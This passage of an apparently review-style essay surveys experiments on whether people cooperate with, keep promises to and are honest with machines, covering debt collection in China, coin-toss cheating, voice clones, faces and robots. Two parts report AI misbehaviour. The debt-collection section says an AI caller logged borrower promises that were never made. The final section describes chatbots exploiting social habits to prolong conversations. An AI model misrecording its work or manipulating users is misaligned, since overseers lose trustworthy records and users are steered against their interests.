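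People who send a machine to act for them may also get less sympathy than a bystander, because they chose to send it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people rated a machine's division of money as less socially appropriate than a human's when the recipient could not refuse. They did not object in the same way to a machine rejecting an offer. If people think a person should divide the money, they may hold it against someone who leaves the job to a machine. This cannot explain everything, because people also cooperated less in the simplest version of Dvorak and colleagues' study, where ChatGPT was put in charge at random.

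### Groups that show only a total

The group experiment by Mutzner and colleagues found no machine penalty. Participants played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups that each included one program, labelled either human or AI. After each round, players saw the group's total contribution and their own earnings, but not individual members' contributions.

Contributions started at 40 to 50 of the 100 tokens and drifted down to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The two kinds of group differed by 0.4 tokens on average, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 5 tokens, or 5% of each player's allowance. Under both labels, players thought it very inappropriate to contribute nothing, found contributions of 50 or more broadly acceptable, and accurately guessed their group's actual contributions. The label also made no detectable difference when players later made a one-off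 choice in a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group.

This is good evidence that one AI member doesn't stop people from cooperating in a mostly human group. It is weak evidence that they would treat the AI itself fairly, because they couldn't single it out. A player who kept a token gained 0.625 tokens and took 0.375 from each of the other three members. Two of those three were people, so a player who cared nothing about the AI would still have been taking money from people.

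Players also showed little sign of noticing what the program did. Their contributions did not differ reliably whether it gave everything, copied the group's average or gave nothing in every round. If players did not notice a member who never contributed, a label on that member was unlikely to matter. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the human majority may have protected the norm. That would fit the penalty that Makovi and colleagues found when people believed all their partners were machines.

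The label may have had some effect. People in groups with an AI label agreed slightly less that they had matched their behaviour to what the group expected of them. This was one question among many, so the result may be due to chance, but a weaker sense of obligation would produce this kind of difference.

### Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from their earlier experiments. They translated the instructions into Japanese and kept the design the same. Each person played one round of either the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, for a bonus of up to ¥200 in Japan and $2 in the United States. They had predicted that people in both countries would exploit the AI more than a human, though perhaps less so in Japan. In Japan, they found no difference in how much people exploited the two.

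One common explanation is that Buddhist and animist traditions hold that objects can have souls. Karpus and colleagues also cite research in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can experience emotions. That belief gives people more reason to feel guilty about cheating a robot, which would fit the guilt that Japanese players reported. But a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in several Western countries did, perhaps because they had met more robots. People may therefore feel obliged to robots without especially liking them.

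In Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment in Osaka, participants offered about 8% less to an AI than to a human, close to the 7% reduction that Dvorak and colleagues found in the ultimatum game with ChatGPT. So people in Japan do treat machines differently from people in some situations. The Osaka participants knew that the AI's points would go to nobody, which may have removed the reason to be generous. They were also mostly students who used ChatGPT regularly, while Karpus and colleagues' Japanese sample had an average age of 45 and took part more than a year before ChatGPT existed. Either difference could explain why the two studies' results conflict.

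The comparison covers only two countries, so it cannot show which feature of Japanese life matters or whether the result will last. In *Cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents*, LMU Munich's account of the study, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York if people in Japan treat robots with the same respect as humans. The traffic example is apt because Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers deny the right of way at junctions to autonomous vehicles more often than to other human drivers. An experiment at real junctions in both countries would test the conjecture better than another game played for $2.

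### Would larger sums change the answer?

Most of these experiments involve little money. A player's whole allowance in a round of Mutzner and colleagues' game was worth under 7 pence. A round of mutual cooperation with Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot paid £2.40, and in Osaka ¥4,000 was at stake, though only one round in ten counted. Comparing the penalty across these studies would not show the effect of money, because their games, partners and participants all differ.

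The simple formula for social preferences predicts that the amount of money at stake does not affect whether people share. If every payoff in Ana's game were a hundred times larger, sharing with a human would be worth $210 to her and taking everything $200, so she would still share. The formula may be wrong about this, because guilt might offset about the same number of dollars however large the payoffs are.

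Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cheating a person feels as bad to someone as losing $5, and cheating a machine as bad as losing 50 cents. This player would cheat neither partner for 20 cents, only the machine for $2, and both for $20. An experimenter would find a machine penalty only at $2. This could also explain why people offer machines small courtesies and brief favours yet keep the money in a $2 game, without assuming that they apply only some kinds of norm to machines.

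Few experiments seem to test how people treat a machine when more money is at risk. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the size of the stake and whether the opponent was a human or an AI in the ultimatum game, but language models made the decisions. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) also studied how language models respond to larger sums. It compared them with human proposers, but it doesn't show how people would treat a machine either.

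Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) ran online experiments in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms. They tested a theoretical threshold above which incentives are strong enough for players to cooperate. The threshold predicted people's behaviour better when they faced an algorithm that maximised profit. This suggests that people consider incentives when dealing with a machine they know is calculating. However, the threshold depends on how payoffs compare with one another, which can stay the same while the total grows.

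A direct test would use the last move of the trust game, where expectations no longer matter, and offer $2, $20 or $200 to people who had just been trusted by either a human or a machine. The researchers would also have to tell participants who, if anyone, would receive the machine's share.

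## Do people keep promises to a machine and tell it the truth?

Debt collection tests people's sense of obligation at higher stakes than most laboratory games. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses both human and AI callers to collect late payments, which averaged 1,128 yuan (about $160). Most people see repaying a debt as a moral duty, and the callers try to add a second duty by getting the borrower to promise aloud to pay.

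### Two comparisons inside one lender

The first comparison uses a company rule for borrowers who have fallen behind before. The lender permanently leaves almost all of their debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal outstanding to AI callers, while human callers take over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden change in repayment at the cut-off should come from the change of caller. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Borrowers did not know the rule, and those just above and below the cut-off had similar ages, credit scores and education.

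After a month, the lender had recovered 73% of the overdue amount just below the line and 82% just above it. These figures count later repayments slightly less, to allow for lost interest. The nine-point gap was the widest of the year and had narrowed to about five points after twelve months. It nearly closed for borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder, and stayed wider for those with poor scores.

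The nine-point difference reflects much more than the caller's voice. Human callers rang two to four times as often in the first 25 days. They also phoned the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, far more often. On the tenth day, these contacts received 17% of calls just above the line and under 2% just below it.

The second comparison is a randomized experiment. Each month the company picks a random 10% of larger debts for testing, and the researchers analysed those of people who had fallen behind for the second time, 147,424 in all. AI callers handled a random half of them for the first four days of calling before human callers took over, and human callers handled the rest throughout. After four days, the lender had recovered 39% of the money in the AI group and 51% in the human group. The gap shrank to two percentage points within five days of the handover and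 to less than one point after a month, but it never fully closed.

Borrowers in the AI group were also more likely to miss later payments. In the following month 62.7% of them were late, compared with 60.4% of the others, and the difference was still 1.3 percentage points a year later. Choi and colleagues interpret this as lasting alienation from the company. But the company kept borrowers in the same group if they fell behind again, so many in the AI group would have received AI calls again and may simply have learned that calls in the first few days after a missed payment were easy to ignore.

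### Fewer promises, less often kept

To study promises more closely, Choi and colleagues examined the first call each borrower answered on the first day of calling. They also separately examined borrowers who answered their first call of the day between 9 and 9:30 a.m., when neither kind of caller had yet tried to reach them.

| Outcome | AI, any time | Human, any time | AI, 9–9:30 a.m. | Human, 9–9:30 a.m. |
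|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of call | 28 seconds | 47 seconds | 29 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Borrower promised to pay | 44% | 65% | 47% | 68% |
| Paid something that day, after promising | 34% | 54% | 40% | 60% |
| Paid something that day, without promising | 22% | 28% | 24% | 33% |

Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human one, and less likely to keep the promises they made to the AI. After adjusting for the time of the call, borrowers who had promised a human they would pay were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who had spoken to a human without promising. Among borrowers called by the AI, the difference was 13 points.

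People who promise to pay may have been planning to pay anyway, so we can't tell from either figure how much a promise changes behaviour. But if only the most willing borrowers promised an AI, while human callers also persuaded reluctant ones to promise, the promises made to humans should have been broken more often.

The AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. Same-day payment was still more common among people who promised a human, although this difference should have made it less common.

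The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers had not made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found no promise in 16 of them. If those 16% paid as rarely as other borrowers who had made no promise, about 37% of the borrowers who did promise paid that day, still far below 54%. Human callers had good reason to be careful, since each false record took 300 yuan off a monthly salary of around 5,000.

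A promise to the AI may also have been vaguer from the start. In several sample transcripts, the borrower answers a request for payment within two hours with little more than "uh-huh". Human callers could record a promise only if the borrower committed explicitly, and saying "I'll pay by tomorrow night" to a person is harder to forget than saying "uh-huh". The difference may therefore come partly from what borrowers said and partly from how bound they felt by it.

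### Was the AI just a worse caller?

Shorter calls don't explain the result. In the early-morning calls, the AI's conversations were longer than the human callers', but the AI still got promises about 20 percentage points less often, and a smaller share of those promises were kept.

The number and timing of calls explain some of the gap. Human callers rang each borrower about six times on the first day, and the AI rang fewer than five times. Human callers typically rang back about an hour and a half after a promise, while the AI took over three and a half hours. The company assigned borrowers to callers at random, so Choi and colleagues could estimate the effect of these habits by comparing human callers who differed in them. Applied to the AI, the estimates account for roughly 3 points of the 8.8-point gap in money collected on the first day. The estimates are imprecise and assume that an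 extra call from a machine works as well as one from a person.

The timing of payments is consistent with these follow-up calls having an effect. About 5% of borrowers had paid within 15 minutes of the first answered call, whether the caller was a human or a machine. The gap opened over the next few hours, while human callers were ringing back. Promises to a human could also have weighed on people during the day, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

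Pressure from family and colleagues also explains part of the gap, but not all of it. From April 2022 the company stopped all callers from contacting emergency contacts in the first days. The gap at the end of the third day of calling was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it.

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the AI was bad at persuasion. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. When one borrower said a typhoon had left many people stranded, it replied that the loan's funder was pressing for repayment. A human who gave such replies would probably also get few promises.

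The company upgraded the software five times during the study, and the gap stayed wide. The fifth version's promise rate was about 8 points lower than the fourth's, but it collected about as much money, so either promises to the AI meant little or the new version was stricter about what it counted as a promise. Choi and colleagues also tested whether any weak start does lasting harm. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced human caller paid less at first but caught up within days. But these weak starts reduced early payments much less than the AI did, and the researchers accept that an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting harm.

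Promises to the AI probably bound people less, but the evidence cannot show how much of the gap this explains. To measure that, the lender would have needed human callers who followed the AI's script, or one voice that some borrowers believed was a person and others believed was a machine.

### Did borrowers know they were talking to an AI?

The company's sample scripts suggest that nobody told borrowers that the caller was an AI. In the scripts, the caller asks for the borrower by name, names the lender and states the debt without saying that it is an AI. But Choi and colleagues describe the synthetic voice as "easily recognized as not human", so most borrowers could probably tell, though the researchers did not ask them.

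AI and human calls were about equally likely to end within ten seconds, so the AI voice didn't make people hang up right away. Any effect it had came later in the call or afterwards.

The debts in the study date from 2021 and 2022, so its results may not carry over to callers with more natural voices. An experiment on sales calls comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing that the caller is an AI, because it varied whether the AI disclosed this. Choi and colleagues suggest that once people can no longer tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume that every caller is a machine and become less cooperative with human callers too.

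### Lying about ten coin tosses

A borrower may break a promise by choice or because they ran out of money. Experiments on cheating avoid this ambiguity because participants can always tell the truth.

In the main experiment in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) had 468 students in Zurich toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2. Nobody could check the results, and the researchers told participants that there would be no follow-up questions. Some students reported to an experimenter by Skype voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated line that used recordings of the experimenters' voices.

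No individual lie is detectable, but the average is revealing. Honest people should win half their tosses. If people report a share *m* of their losing tosses as wins, the share of all tosses reported as wins will be

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1.

People who called the experimenter reported winning about 54% of the time, which implies that they misreported about 8% of their losing tosses. This estimated cheating rate was 12% by text chat, 20% on the automated line and 23% on the form, so cheating depended much more on whether a person was at the other end than on whether people spoke or typed. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information gives combined rates of 9% with a person and 22% with a bot, but wrongly describes them as the share of people who cheated.

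People also seemed more willing to tell an implausible lie to a machine than to a person. If everyone were honest, 5.5% of participants would report winning eight or more tosses by chance. Among those reporting to a person, 8.4% claimed that many wins, compared with 20.9% of those reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easier to pass off as luck, were about equally common in both groups.

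In a second experiment, 380 new participants reported one set of tosses on a form, then chose whether to report another by form or by calling the experimenter. About half chose to call. Participants were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round, which suggests that people inclined to cheat expected to feel uncomfortable lying to a person.

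Two earlier experiments found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports. Maréchal and colleagues point out that these studies changed two things at once, replacing the person with a machine and speech with text. Their own design separates the two changes, and they got almost the same result for calls and forms when they repeated the experiment a year later.

When people might be caught lying, they don't always cheat more with a machine than with a human. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants knew that a human or a machine might check their report and penalise a lie. When the rules for checking were clear, people cheated about equally with both. When the rules were vague, they cheated more with the machine, and fewer of them cheated only a little, as they tended to be completely honest or claim the maximum.

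### No one to wrong, or no one to judge

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why people are less honest with machines. The first is that lying to a machine causes little guilt, because a machine can't be hurt or let down. The second is that it causes little embarrassment, because a machine won't think less of a liar. Choi and colleagues mention both. For the second they cite, among other work, a study by LaMothe and Bobek (2020) of whether people are more willing to lie about their taxes to a computer or to a human.

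Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, favour the first explanation. They found that people expected to feel less guilty about cheating an AI. Differences in how warm, competent or able to detect cheating the AI seemed did not explain the result. Players in the economic games also felt less guilt about exploiting a machine.

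Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, in *No one is watching*, favour the second. They asked people in Britain to imagine buying a £1,000 computer online and being given a 30% discount by mistake instead of 10%. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their willingness to keep the extra £200 at 5.4 when an AI agent was serving them and 4.7 when an employee called Alex was. The difference was statistically accounted for by participants worrying less about making a bad impression on the AI, and not by a sense of being entitled to the money.

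In a follow-up with 241 people, fear of judgement mattered most when participants cared relatively little about being moral and the company was unlikely to notice the mistake, though this result was only just statistically significant. Espartel and colleagues also asked some people to write about a time they had worried about being judged. This did not make them feel more judged by the AI, which suggests that the feeling depends on what people think a machine can do, not on how much they are thinking about judgement.

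These studies asked people what they would do in imagined situations, and inferred the cause from feelings that tend to occur together. Someone who expects a shop assistant to think badly of them probably also expects to feel guilty. Of the eight earlier papers that Espartel and colleagues list, four point to guilt, one to fear of judgement, and the others to factors such as perceived risk or social pressure. The papers may disagree partly because the teams chose to measure different feelings.

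The coin-toss experiment is better evidence because it measured real lies. The researchers supplied the money in every version, so lying always took money from the same source. But lying to a person also wrongs them by deceiving them, so changing the listener changed both who could judge the liar and whether a person was deceived. Guilt about deceiving someone should discourage even small lies, yet people claimed six or seven wins about as often to a person as to a machine. Only claims that would make them look dishonest were rarer when made to a person. This supports fear of judgement over guilt as the explanation, at least where nobody in particular loses money.

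A cleaner test would vary the listener and the victim separately. Participants could report their tosses to either a person or a machine, and the money they gained by lying could come from either another participant or the research budget. If guilt towards the victim keeps people honest, they should lie less when the money comes from another participant, whether they report to a person or a machine. If fear of judgement keeps them honest, they should lie less to a person, wherever the money comes from.

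A lender could run a similar test by having its AI callers tell some borrowers that a named employee will see whether they keep their promise, and tell others that an employee's pay depends on it. If the first message alone increased repayment, the main problem would be that nobody seems to be watching, whereas if only the second worked, it would be that nobody seems to lose anything when a promise is broken. Both messages would have to be true, and the second comes close to emotional blackmail. Both would already be true of human callers at this lender. Their pay depends on what they collect, and a caller who gets a promise keeps the case until the end of the next day, so a borrower who breaks it may well hear from the same person again.

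People may see some machines as more able to judge them than others. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than they did alone if it showed signs of being aware of the situation, even though it could not intervene or punish them. Feeling noticed can apparently restrain people even when they know the observer is a machine.

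### Telling a machine embarrassing things

If fear of judgement keeps people honest about money, it should also make them less honest about themselves. A patient may understate his drinking to a doctor because he wants the doctor's good opinion, but he has less reason to lie on a form. This fits the evidence that people answer sensitive questions more truthfully when a computer asks them. Reeves and Nass mentioned that evidence in the 1990s but did not gather it themselves.

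In more recent experiments, consumers were more willing to lie to an AI agent than to a human for material gain, but less willing to lie to it to make themselves look good. The second result makes sense if people boast to win approval and expect none from a machine. It is hard to explain if people lie to machines only because there is no one to wrong, since they would then make a harmless boast to a machine at least as readily as to a person.

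*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI communication about debt among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. People felt more stigma when dealing with a human, but they also found the human fairer and more empathetic and were more inclined to reciprocate. They trusted both equally. Employees of a debt collection firm worked on the study, and the firm has an interest in showing that AI contact is kinder to debtors without reducing their trust. The study measured feelings, not repayments. Still, its findings fit those from China, since a borrower who feels less ashamed and less inclined to reciprocate would probably also feel less pressure to pay.

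People may be franker with a machine even when they know that a person will see their answers later. The students in Zurich knew that an experimenter would pay them according to their reported wins, yet they lied more to the form and the recorded voice than to the experimenter directly. Having to lie to someone in the moment seems to have held them back. If the same is true of secrets, a patient might tell a clinic's chatbot about his drinking even though his doctor will read the transcript, which would help the doctor treat him. A lender or an insurer could use the same frankness to learn things that customers would not have told its staff.

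## Do a voice, a face or a body make people feel more obliged?

The AI debt collectors spoke to borrowers and still got fewer promises than human callers did, so a voice is not enough to make people treat a machine like a person. People might still treat a machine with a voice, a face or a body better than one that only uses text, but they may only be more polite to it. Most experiments on humanlike design measure how much people like a machine, how human it seems or whether it persuades them, and far fewer measure whether people will give anything up for it.

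The usual reason to expect a voice, face or body to make people feel more obliged is that it leads them to think the machine has a mind, and they then feel they owe it something. Either step can fail. A cue can also change behaviour without these steps, as when a smile leads a player to expect cooperation, which makes cooperating a better choice.

### Voice

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) concludes from earlier research that synthetic speech makes a system seem more like a person than text does, even to people who know it is artificial.

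The impression depends on the voice, though. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, 450 people used a virtual assistant that either wrote or spoke. Participants found the speaking version less human, contrary to what the researchers expected. Those who found the assistant more human also had a better opinion of the brand and were more inclined to buy. Listening took more mental effort than reading, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

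*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2024) reports the reverse for a better voice. 212 people talked with an agent that recommended a camera, and a voice agent was more persuasive than a text agent when it adjusted its stress and intonation to what the user already knew. How human and how personalised the agent seemed statistically accounted for the difference. The researchers suggest that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before it seems human. That would reconcile the two results, since a voice that stresses the wrong words would remind listeners that they are talking to a machine, and plain text would not.

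Neither experiment provides much evidence about obligation, because someone who buys a recommended camera benefits from the purchase and can follow good advice without feeling they owe the adviser anything.

Experiments with current chatbots have also mostly measured outcomes other than obligation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. The differences were tiny, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales of four or five points. With longer use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed.

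These comparisons are hard to interpret because a pleasant voice may make people talk for longer, so adjusting for time could remove part of the voice's effect. Novelty may matter too, since *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the study. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) reports that a four-week trial of text and two voice modes found no significant effect of the mode on loneliness or on socialising with real people. It argues that researchers should test separately whether a voice has become more humanlike and whether it changes what people feel or do.

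Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and a well-informed AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and covered more ideas than students who typed. These differences don't show that the students who spoke felt more obliged to the AI.

Telling a machine something private is closer to a sacrifice, and a voice seems to discourage it. *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023) found in a series of online experiments that people preferred to disclose information to humans by voice but to AI agents by text, which they saw as the authentic way for a machine to communicate. The result fits better with the idea that people have separate scripts for machines, in which typing is normal. If more humanlike cues always produced more social behaviour,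 people should have preferred to confide in the AI that spoke.

When money was at stake in the Zurich coin-toss experiment, people cheated almost as much when they reported to a recorded human voice, with no person listening, as when they filled in a silent form.

### A voice that sounds like the listener

In one experiment, a cloned voice changed what people did with their money. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) reports a version of the trust game with 1,118 participants in the United States and Canada. Participants first phoned a number and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the researchers a recording of their voice. They then decided whether to play with a partner, which was always an AI program. If they stayed out, the game ended. If they played, the partner could either take some money and leave them with nothing, or roll a die with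 a five-in-six chance of giving both sides a payoff.

Before deciding, some participants received a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll. The message came as text, in a standard male computer voice, or in a synthetic clone of the participant's own voice. The program always rolled, so it never broke its promise, but participants did not know that when they decided.

Overall, 75% chose to play. Rates calculated from the researchers' regression were roughly 68% with no message, 79% with the standard voice, 82% with text and 86% with the clone. People played clearly more often with the clone than with the standard voice or no message, but not reliably more often than with text, so most of the clone's advantage over no message may have come from the promise itself.

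A follow-up with 666 people, all of whom knew their partner was an AI, compared the clone with the standard voice and with randomly chosen voices. The more closely a voice matched the participant's in features such as pitch, the more likely that person was to play. *Digital Lyrebirds*, the journal version, adds that clearer, better audio made the effect larger. The researchers conclude that the clone worked partly because it made the partner seem similar to the participant. This is different from seeming human, since a random human-sounding voice is as human as one's own.

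As in other trust games, though, the first move reflects what people expect of their partner, not whether they would keep a promise to it. Swapping the roles would test whether they keep promises. The program would move first, and a person who had heard its voice would then choose between rolling the die and keeping the money.

An older experiment suggests that a voice can even reduce cooperation. In a 1996 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Waters, as Schanke and colleagues describe it, people were less likely to cooperate with a computer that had a humanlike voice than with a text-based computer or a person. A plausible explanation is that the voice led people to expect a human partner, and they were disappointed when a 1990s computer fell short. Children's social responses to robots may have faded for the same reason. But this explanation was proposed after the results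 were known, and today's computer voices are much better.

### Faces

A face, unlike a plain label, can show what a partner thinks of the last move. In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013) tested whether people respond to a facial expression itself or to the person they imagine behind it.

In their first experiment, 126 students played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a virtual human. Some of these characters had cooperative expressions, smiling after both sides cooperated and looking regretful after exploiting the student. Others had competitive expressions, smiling after exploiting the student and looking regretful after both sides cooperated. The researchers told half the students that a computer program controlled the character and the other half that another student did. The same program controlled all the characters,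 defecting in the first round and then copying the student's previous move. Students earned points towards a lottery for $100.

| What students believed | Cooperative face | Competitive face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student controlled it | 73% | 55% | 18 points |
| A computer controlled it | 64% | 54% | 10 points |

The cooperative face raised cooperation reliably only when students thought a person was behind it. De Melo and colleagues conclude that the same expressions have less influence when people attribute them to a computer.

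The data are too weak to support that conclusion. With only about 20 students in each group, the ten-point difference for the computer could be due to chance, but so could the eight-point gap between the two differences. The figures also leave out the third of students who did not see both joy and regret, and whether they saw both depended partly on their own moves. According to the paper, the pattern was the same with everyone included, but the experiment would need several times as many people to show that a smile has less effect when it comes from a machine.

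In a second experiment, 78 people played a seller negotiating the price, warranty and service contract for a batch of phones. The character they faced looked either neutral or angry but made the same sequence of offers. People conceded more to the angry character, but again the effect was significant only when they believed that a person controlled it. An angry face works in negotiation because people take it as a sign that the other side wants a lot and may walk away. They may not read a computer's scowl that way if they assume that nobody is annoyed.

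In both experiments the face changed behaviour that affected winnings, but mainly by giving people information. A student who saw a regretful face had reason to expect better treatment next time, and one who saw an angry face had reason to fear losing the deal, so students could respond to either face without feeling that they owed anything.

Evidence on whether a face makes people trust an AI negotiator is less direct. Sondern and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fu and colleagues, asked people to imagine negotiating over a job with either a human or an AI. Participants expected to trust the AI less and to feel less satisfied with the negotiation, even when the AI had an avatar. Nobody bargained or lost money, so the study measured only expectations. In the politeness experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, an avatar did slow the decline in users' politeness. Together, the two studies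 suggest that a face can keep people polite for longer without making them trust an AI as much as a person.

### Bodies

The effect of a robot's body is difficult to separate from the effects of its other features in the experiments that asked people to make a sacrifice. A robot in the room still seems to be the machine people are most likely to treat as a person, because it shares their space, can look at things and can approach people.

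Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, had about 500 students in Milan play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a humanoid robot. Students cooperated more with the human, so a humanlike body was not enough to remove the machine penalty. They also cooperated more after their partner had reacted aloud to what happened in the game. The experiment does not show whether a body reduces the penalty, because it did not test the same program on a screen.

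By contrast, in a 2013 ultimatum game experiment that Schanke and colleagues cite, people reasoned in much the same way about offers from a humanlike robot and offers from a person. They may have applied the norm of fairness to both. They may also have thought mostly about the money they would get, such as $2 out of $10.

How a robot uses its body may matter more than whether it has one. Lee, Lucas and Gratch (2021), in *Comparing mind perception in strategic exchanges*, describe a study in which people judged how far a robot, a computer and a human acted with intention. People attributed little intention to the robot or the computer when the task was simply to identify objects, but they attributed more to the robot than to the computer when the robot looked selectively at objects as if it had a goal. Robots and avatars that seemed aware of what was going on have also reduced cheating, but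 people may have felt ashamed at being watched without feeling obliged to be honest with the robot.

It is hard to tell whether people who obey a robot or refuse to switch one off feel obliged to it, even though both acts respond directly to what the robot asks. Suppose an experimenter asks a student to turn off a robot at the end of a session, and the robot pleads with her not to. If she leaves it on, she may feel sorry for it, but she may also be curious about what it will do next, worry about breaking expensive equipment, or guess that the plea is part of the test and that the experimenter hopes she will listen. Leaving it on also requires no sacrifice from her, so it is closer to a courtesy than an obligation.

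Two changes would make the test stricter. The experimenter could offer students $5 to switch the robot off, and could vary whether the same plea to be left on came from a robot in the room, a video of that robot or a line of text. If students gave up the $5 more often for the robot in the room, its physical presence would have made a difference. Tests of obedience need a similar comparison. A student who keeps doing a dull task because a robot tells her to may be obeying the researcher who put the robot in charge, so the experiment should also give the same order through a printed sheet and through a human.

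### From cue to mind

Humanlike cues do less to make people perceive a mind in a machine than talk of humanlike machines suggests. De Melo and colleagues asked students to rate the characters on scales such as "unconscious" to "conscious" and "mechanical" to "organic". Characters that students believed a person controlled scored 4.9 out of 7, against 4.1 for those they believed a computer controlled, although the faces were identical. Whether the face was cooperative or competitive made no reliable difference to these ratings. A smile could therefore make a supposed person a more attractive partner without noticeably changing how conscious or lifelike the character seemed.

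Brain studies that de Melo and colleagues review also suggest that a face does little to override the belief that a partner is a machine. Areas of the brain associated with working out what others think tend to be more active when people play economic games with a human than with a computer. One team found the same difference when both kinds of partner appeared as virtual humans with three-dimensional bodies and faces. Brain activity is only an indirect sign of what someone is thinking, but it does not depend on what people are willing to say about machine minds.

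People do not always treat a machine worse when they perceive less of a mind in it. Another study in the same review found the usual difference in brain activity but no difference in how often people cooperated with humans and computers.

People who call a voice humanlike may mean only that it sounds fluent, intelligent or pleasant, not that it seems able to feel. If humanlike cues mostly make a machine seem more capable, people may hold it more responsible for what it does without becoming more reluctant to harm it.

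### From mind to obligation

Lee and colleagues tested the second link by telling people what kind of mind a machine had instead of giving them cues. Some participants read that the machine had state-of-the-art artificial intelligence and could do sophisticated logical thinking, while others read that its intelligence was simple. Separately, some read that it felt emotions and others that it did not.

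In the dictator game, where the machine had no say, people gave more to a machine that supposedly had feelings. In the ultimatum game, where it could refuse, people offered more both to machines that supposedly had feelings and to those that supposedly had greater cognitive ability. People have a selfish reason to satisfy a clever machine that can refuse their offer, but no selfish reason to give anything in the dictator game. The dictator game result is therefore the best evidence that people feel more obliged to a machine they believe has feelings, because they gave up something for a machine that could neither reward nor punish them.

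The effect did not carry over to a longer exchange. In a second study, people negotiated with machines that could chat, react to emojis and change their expression. All the machines used the same negotiating tactic. People sent more happy and surprised emojis and more emotional messages to the machines with supposed feelings, and thought these machines had a greater claim to fair and compassionate treatment. But they did not make larger concessions to them, and these machines earned no more points than the others.

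In negotiation, machines that people believed to be less capable earned more points than those they believed to be more capable. People may have been gentler with a weak opponent or more guarded with a strong one. Either explanation suggests that designers are unlikely to get an agent a better deal by making it sound more intelligent.

The dictator game result is also limited because telling someone that a machine feels emotions is a much stronger intervention than giving it a warm voice. Participants may also have taken the statement as a hint about how the researchers wanted them to behave. Lee and colleagues distinguish between expressing an emotion and having one, since a smile can be a tactic. A voice or face would have to persuade people that the feeling is real to have the same effect as the description.

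An experiment could test whether a voice makes people sense feelings in a machine and therefore give it more. Participants would play the dictator game with one program, whose winnings would go to nobody, so that concern for a human beneficiary could not explain any generosity. Some would hear the program speak and others would read the same words. Half of each group would also learn, truthfully, that the researchers had no evidence that the program could feel anything. If the voice increased giving by making people sense feelings in the program, it should have much less effect on those who learned this. If it increased giving equally in both halves, it would be working in some other way, such as by making the program seem similar to the participants, improving their mood or making them want to look generous to the researchers.

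## Can products exploit the social habits of their users?

Users' small courtesies toward a chatbot can be worth a good deal to the company that runs it, even if those users feel no deep duty to the chatbot. Answering one more question out of politeness takes a user a few seconds but prolongs the conversation, which may bring the company another advertisement view, more personal data, or a subscription from someone who has used up the free allowance.

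In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues treat the exploitation of social habits as a new kind of dark pattern, a term for designs that steer users against their own interests. Older dark patterns exploit biases such as the fear of scarcity, which a countdown timer triggers. The new ones exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. Because people often follow social norms without deliberating, a designer needs only a cue that triggers a norm and a product that profits when people follow it.

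A product can rely on a social norm without exploiting its users. A chatbot that asks how many people someone is cooking for also depends on the habit of answering questions, but the cook gets a better recipe. This reliance becomes exploitation when the answer serves the company and the user would rather end the conversation.

### Answering when spoken to

Most people feel they should answer a question. Hiniker and colleagues studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, along with chat logs from people who had AI partners. General-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude often praised a request, answered it and then offered something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes.

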